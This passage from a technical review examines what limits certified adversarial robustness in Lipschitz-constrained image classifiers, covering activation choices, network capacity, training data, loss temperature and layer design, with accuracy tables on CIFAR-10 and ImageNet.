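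The 0.96 figure is directly relevant to Leino's argument because the unitary-gradient network is piecewise linear. Its certificates can't be exact at every sharp corner, but on these images they covered 96% of the measured distance on average. The true share may be higher because the search can miss the nearest adversarial example. Most of the looseness in the other three networks therefore probably comes from gradients that are too short rather than from flat level sets.

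Training may have achieved this tightness by avoiding sharp corners near the data, and lost some accuracy as a result. The best unitary-gradient network classified 72.7% of normalised images correctly, compared with 79.0% for LargeConvNet. Enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels across raised its accuracy to 76.8%. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues attribute the gain to the later layers having more room for convolutions.

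In a separate comparison on raw images, an enlarged-input network had higher certified accuracy than the other three networks at every radius tested up to 0.5. Its ordinary accuracy was also higher (78.4%, compared with 66% to 72% for the others), so tighter certificates explain only part of its lead.

### Learned activations

Training can also choose the shape of each activation. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) stores each activation as a list of values at evenly spaced points and joins them with straight lines. The slope never exceeds 1 if neighbouring values differ by at most the spacing between points. A projection step enforces this limit, and a penalty on changes in slope removes unnecessary kinks.

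These activations, called linear splines, are still piecewise linear, but Ducotterd and colleagues prove that curved ones would not improve their training objective. If each unit may use any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and a finite total change in slope, some optimal network uses only linear splines, each with at most M − 2 kinks, where M is the number of training examples. Each unit receives only M input values, one per training example. Joining its outputs at those values with straight lines leaves the training scores unchanged and doesn't increase the steepest slope or the penalty.

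The same construction applies to certificates. When the computed bound is 1, the certified radius at a training input depends only on the scores at that input. So for any network whose curved activations act on one value at a time, some piecewise-linear network has the same certified radii on all the training data. Norm pooling can also be replaced, by the function max_k u_k·z, where u_k is the direction of the pooled vector for training example k. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals ‖z‖ at every training example.

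Curved level sets therefore can't raise the best possible certified accuracy on a fixed training set. They could still allow smaller networks and give better certificates on new images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the replacement could need almost 50,000 kinks in each unit, and its certificates might be worse between the training inputs.

Even for approximating functions, curved elementwise activations have no advantage over linear splines. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that no elementwise activation with Lipschitz constant 1 lets networks under the same weight limits approximate a larger class of functions than splines with three linear pieces do. With spectral-norm limits, these splines are also at least as expressive as GroupSort.

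Changing the activation has usually made little difference in classification experiments, as with Prach and Lampert's three-piece activation. Replacing MinMax with the absolute value in the unitary-gradient network lowered ordinary accuracy from 72.6% to 71.9% on normalised images. Ducotterd and colleagues report that learned splines clearly outperformed other activations in image reconstruction and at least matched them in fitting functions and estimating distances between distributions, but these tests didn't measure certified accuracy.

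In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) generalise MinMax by learning the line across which each pair of values is reflected. Their Householder activation leaves a pair z unchanged if v·z is positive and otherwise replaces it with z − 2(v·z)v, where v is a learned unit vector. Ducotterd and colleagues prove that, on a bounded set of inputs and under spectral-norm limits, networks with Householder, GroupSort or absolute-value activations can represent exactly the same functions, so learning the line adds no new ones.

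In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues tested a simpler alternative that takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MinMax apart from a rotation before and after.

| Activation in LipNeXt | Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Absolute value, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% |
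| Absolute value, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Absolute value, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The first two activations are equally expressive, so their 0.2-point difference must come from training. The best setting improves on MinMax by only 0.5 points. All four activations are piecewise linear, and all four networks end in norm pooling. A direct test of curved level sets would instead keep the activation fixed and replace the pooling with a piecewise-linear approximation.

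## What limits certified accuracy in trained networks

Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that perfect certified accuracy is possible on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 36/255, because images with different labels are far enough apart. But when Leino wrote in 2023, the best deterministic methods had reached only about 60%, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. Networks whose hidden layers are all piecewise linear have since closed more than half of that gap, so such layers did not limit certified accuracy to about 60%, though they may still make high certified accuracy harder to reach.

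### Progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Several recent designs build on LiResNet, a residual network in which each block adds its output to its input. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) enlarged LiResNet and trained it on both real and computer-generated images. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet, which uses a new kind of orthogonal layer.

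The largest networks so far are versions of LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues designed to scale up efficiently. Many earlier designs recompute each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every training step, whereas LipNeXt updates the matrix directly with small rotations. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move a quarter of the channels by one pixel. Each shift is followed by another orthogonal matrix and the absolute-value activation described earlier, so every hidden layer is piecewise linear and only the final norm pooling is curved.

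The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | – | no | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| LiResNet, enlarged | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| LiResNet, enlarged | 83 million | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
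| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Certified accuracy rises by 23.3 percentage points from the first row to the last. Fewer classification errors account for 15.7 of these points, and a drop in correctly classified but uncertified images accounts for the other 7.6.

Certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet. A LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 41.2% at radius 36/255, and another, trained for larger radii, reached 22.4% at radius 1. Their ordinary accuracies were 57.0% and 41.0%, and no certifier can raise their certified accuracies above those figures.

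### How many robust images lack a certificate?

The most direct way to look for weak certificates is to attack the network that the certifier has tested. Leino and colleagues attacked their 2021 network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. Their results divide the CIFAR-10 test images into four groups.

| Outcome at radius 36/255 | Share of test images |
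|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 23.0% |
| Classified correctly, but the attack succeeds | 7.8% |
| Classified correctly, the attack fails, but no certificate | 10.8% |
| Classified correctly and certified | 58.4% |

Any correctly classified images that are robust but uncertified must be among the 10.8% in the third group, so a perfect certifier could have raised this network's certified accuracy to at most 69.2%. The largest LipNeXt reaches 81.7% certified accuracy, so at least 12.5 of the 23.3 points gained since 2021 must come from better decision boundaries.

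The share of images that are robust but uncertified may be well below 10.8%, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of them. The 10.8% also includes the effect of every source of looseness in the certificate. For the same network, Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound of 15.8 and found that the true constant was at least 11.0, so using the exact constant would have lengthened the certified radii by at most 44%. Their lower bounds on the local Lipschitz constants around individual images averaged 3.7. If these estimates are close to the true values, the network is much steeper in some places than it is near typical images, and this weakens every certificate. Gradient-norm-preserving layers can reduce that problem without curved level sets, as in the unitary-gradient network described earlier.

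The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens as the radius grows. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) tested residual networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 4.5 points at radius 36/255, 9.6 at 72/255, 14.1 at 108/255 and 21.7 at 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found the same pattern in networks that label every pixel of an image. The paper suggests that attacks may be too weak to find the worst case, and that the output changes assumed by the certificate become less feasible at larger radii.

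Sharp corners could produce this pattern, but so could any certificate that covers a fixed share of the true distance. If that share is 90%, the certifier fails to certify images whose true distance is between ε and 1.11ε. That range is 0.016 wide at ε = 36/255 and 0.11 wide at ε = 1, so it will usually contain more images at the larger radius.

Piecewise linearity can also lower certified accuracy in ways that an attack test doesn't fully measure. If image networks blunt the corners of their decision boundaries, as Leino's small networks did, some of the reduction appears as misclassified images or successful attacks, which the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy doesn't include. The experiments that changed the network's size, training data, loss function or layers therefore matter too.

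### Capacity

Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can fit its training data. They prove a lower bound on a training loss that penalises small margins. This bound is high only if the class of functions has low complexity, measured by how well its losses can match random signs. They show that this complexity is at most L/τ times the average length of an input, where L is the Lipschitz constant and τ is the margin at which the penalty disappears.

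For CIFAR-10, this complexity limit is too weak to show that capacity is scarce. An image whose 3,072 colour values are all one half has length 28. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, which the √2 rule requires at radius 36/255, the limit is about 140, but the complexity can't exceed 1 because the loss lies between 0 and 1. Since the classes are well separated, some Lipschitz function almost certainly certifies every training image, so any shortage of capacity must come from the particular networks or from how they are trained.

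Experiments show such a shortage. Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet gained little from more than about a dozen blocks and still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training images. They suspect that slight looseness in each block's bound multiplies with depth. Adding eight fully connected layers near the output raised certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%, while adding sixteen gave 73.7%. In the eight-layer version, making the added layers' weights orthogonal and adding residual connections raised it to 75.6%.

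LipNeXt keeps improving at much larger sizes. Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Width, with 32 layers | Certified accuracy | Depth, with width 2,048 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

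Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and adds 3 to 4 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stops helping between 64 and 128 layers. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

These gains are consistent with Leino's argument that piecewise-linear networks need extra capacity to round their level sets. But larger networks can also learn better boundaries, and ordinary accuracy gives some indication of which effect matters more. Rounding the level sets around a fixed boundary would raise certified accuracy without changing ordinary accuracy. Widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy by 7.1 points and ordinary accuracy by 11.2, from 40.5% to 51.7%. Much of the added capacity therefore seems to have improved classification, although some of that improvement could come from boundaries whose corners no longer need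 to be blunted.

The depth results also give little support to the idea that a shortage of linear pieces limits certified accuracy. Folding layers can round a right-angled corner very efficiently if the network is deep enough, yet going from 64 to 128 layers did not help. This is weak evidence, because very deep networks may be harder to train and may never learn the folds.

### Training data

Once networks are large enough, the amount of training data limits their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without adding images, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter version from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the parameters then raised it to 81.7%.

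In the experiment that gives the clearest evidence about data, Hu and colleagues kept the enlarged LiResNet unchanged and varied the mix of real and generated images.

| Training images | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| One generated image for each real one | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Three generated images for each real one | 78.1% | 50.1% |

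Every row used the same architecture, activation and certifier, so the hypothesis class contained a network that certified 8.9 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test images than the one found by training on real images alone. Training therefore accounted for at least 8.9 points of the shortfall in that case.

The generated images contain little new information, because Hu and colleagues produced them with a diffusion model trained on the same CIFAR-10 training set. They then used a second network, pretrained on 940 million photographs, to remove the 20% of generated images that matched their labels least well. That network brought in outside knowledge, but the filtering added less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

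Hu and colleagues think the generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. In their view, a Lipschitz network trained on real images uses much of its capacity on outliers and on images very close to the boundary. As evidence, they note that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. But adding these images also greatly increases the amount of data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

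Leino's explanation also predicts a benefit from more data, since additional training images would encourage rounder level sets in more places. The LiResNet results reported by Lai and colleagues are consistent with some benefit of this kind. When generated images were added to the training data, ordinary accuracy rose by 6.0 points and certified accuracy by 8.3. The share of correctly classified images without a certificate fell from 13.8% to 10.2%. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore came with better classification, and tighter certificates could explain part of the rest.

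*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data and concludes that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise well. This seems to conflict with the finding that LiResNet could not even overfit its training set, but the limiting factor can change with network size. A small network may fail to fit the training images with large enough margins, while a larger one fits them and then needs more images to generalise.

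Data and capacity can also partly replace each other. On ImageNet, BRONet with 86 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 37.6% at 36/255. Training with 2 million generated images raised this to 40.7%, half a percentage point below a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters trained without generated images.

### The training loss

A Lipschitz network can have high ordinary accuracy and still certify few images, depending on the loss used to train it. Béthune and colleagues study this with a temperature τ, which multiplies the network's scores before the loss is computed. With two classes, a correctly classified image with margin m contributes ln(1 + e^(−τm)) to the loss.

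Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant 1, so that the margin is also the certified radius. With τ = 1, increasing the margin from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.51, so minimizing the loss encourages larger certified radii. With τ = 100, the loss at a margin of 0.2 is already about two billionths, so increasing the margin further barely reduces it. Training then concentrates on images that are misclassified or very close to the boundary.

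With suitable settings, Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to an ordinary accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10, higher than any network in the first table achieved without generated images. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise. This supports their argument that a Lipschitz constraint doesn't restrict the boundary. But these ordinary accuracies don't show that the networks could fit the same labels with margins large enough to certify.

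The loss also affects how certified accuracy varies with radius. Brau and colleagues note that Prach and Lampert added a temperature to their loss and obtained higher certified accuracy at large radii. Prach and Lampert's network, AOL Large, has an ordinary accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and certifies 64.0% of images at 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, trained without generated images, certifies 73.2% at 36/255 but only 43.3% at 108/255. The two networks also use different layers, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

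Lai and colleagues designed their loss to spread margins more evenly. An earlier approach rewarded larger margins on every correctly classified image, however large they already were. The new loss multiplies the usual penalty by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after an adjustment for the desired margin, and β is a positive constant. Images with large margins then have little influence, which leaves more capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, versus 0.275 with the earlier approach and 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy.

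The new loss has a modest effect on certified accuracy at 36/255. It raised BRONet's result on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 70.6%, but lowered its result at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. On ImageNet, it raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

### Layer design

BRONet computes its orthogonal matrices as I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V has fewer columns than rows. Each matrix reverses the part of the input in the column space of V and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves length. The formula is exact, whereas some earlier methods approximate an orthogonal matrix iteratively and may stop before the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

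Lai and colleagues compared seven layer designs in the LiResNet architecture, using the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. This range overstates the effect of layer design, because memory limits forced three designs to use two or six layers instead of twelve. Among the four designs with twelve layers, the best three were within 0.2 points of each other. Orthogonal layers therefore matter mainly because they make it practical to train large networks with tight bounds, and the choice among designs that do this makes little difference.

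Changes to how the network combines information across an image can affect certified accuracy far more. Without its shifts, LipNeXt can't compare neighbouring pixels before the final pooling, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel instead of a quarter of them gives 67.4%.

### Has any experiment isolated piecewise linearity?

The activation tests on LipNeXt described earlier can't show the effect of piecewise linearity, because every activation tested was piecewise linear. Comparisons with randomized smoothing offer a weak test of Leino's suggestion that smoothing's curved frontiers help explain its lead. Hu and colleagues compared the enlarged LiResNet with nine sets of published smoothing results on CIFAR-10. The best smoothing method certified 79.3% of images at radius 0.25 and 39.8% at radius 1, while LiResNet certified 69.5% and 35.1%.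 If rounding corners were the main advantage of smoothing, its lead should probably grow with the radius, because more images then lie within reach of a corner. Instead, the lead fell from 9.8 percentage points to 4.7. However, larger radii also require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify and could hide such an advantage.

An ImageNet experiment by Lai and colleagues comes closest to testing curved level sets in a Lipschitz network. In a LiResNet trained with their new loss, they replaced a learned downsampling layer with norm pooling, which has curved level sets and is also used in LipNeXt.

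| LiResNet on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned downsampling | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| Norm pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by a full point, but certified accuracy rose by only 0.1 points at the two larger radii. If curved level sets helped mainly by certifying robust images near corners, the gain should have been largest at those radii. Replacing a learned layer with norm pooling also changed more than curvature. Norm pooling has no weights to learn and preserves the length of gradients, which the learned layer may have shortened. The hidden layers before the pooling had no curved activations, so a network with curvature throughout could behave differently.
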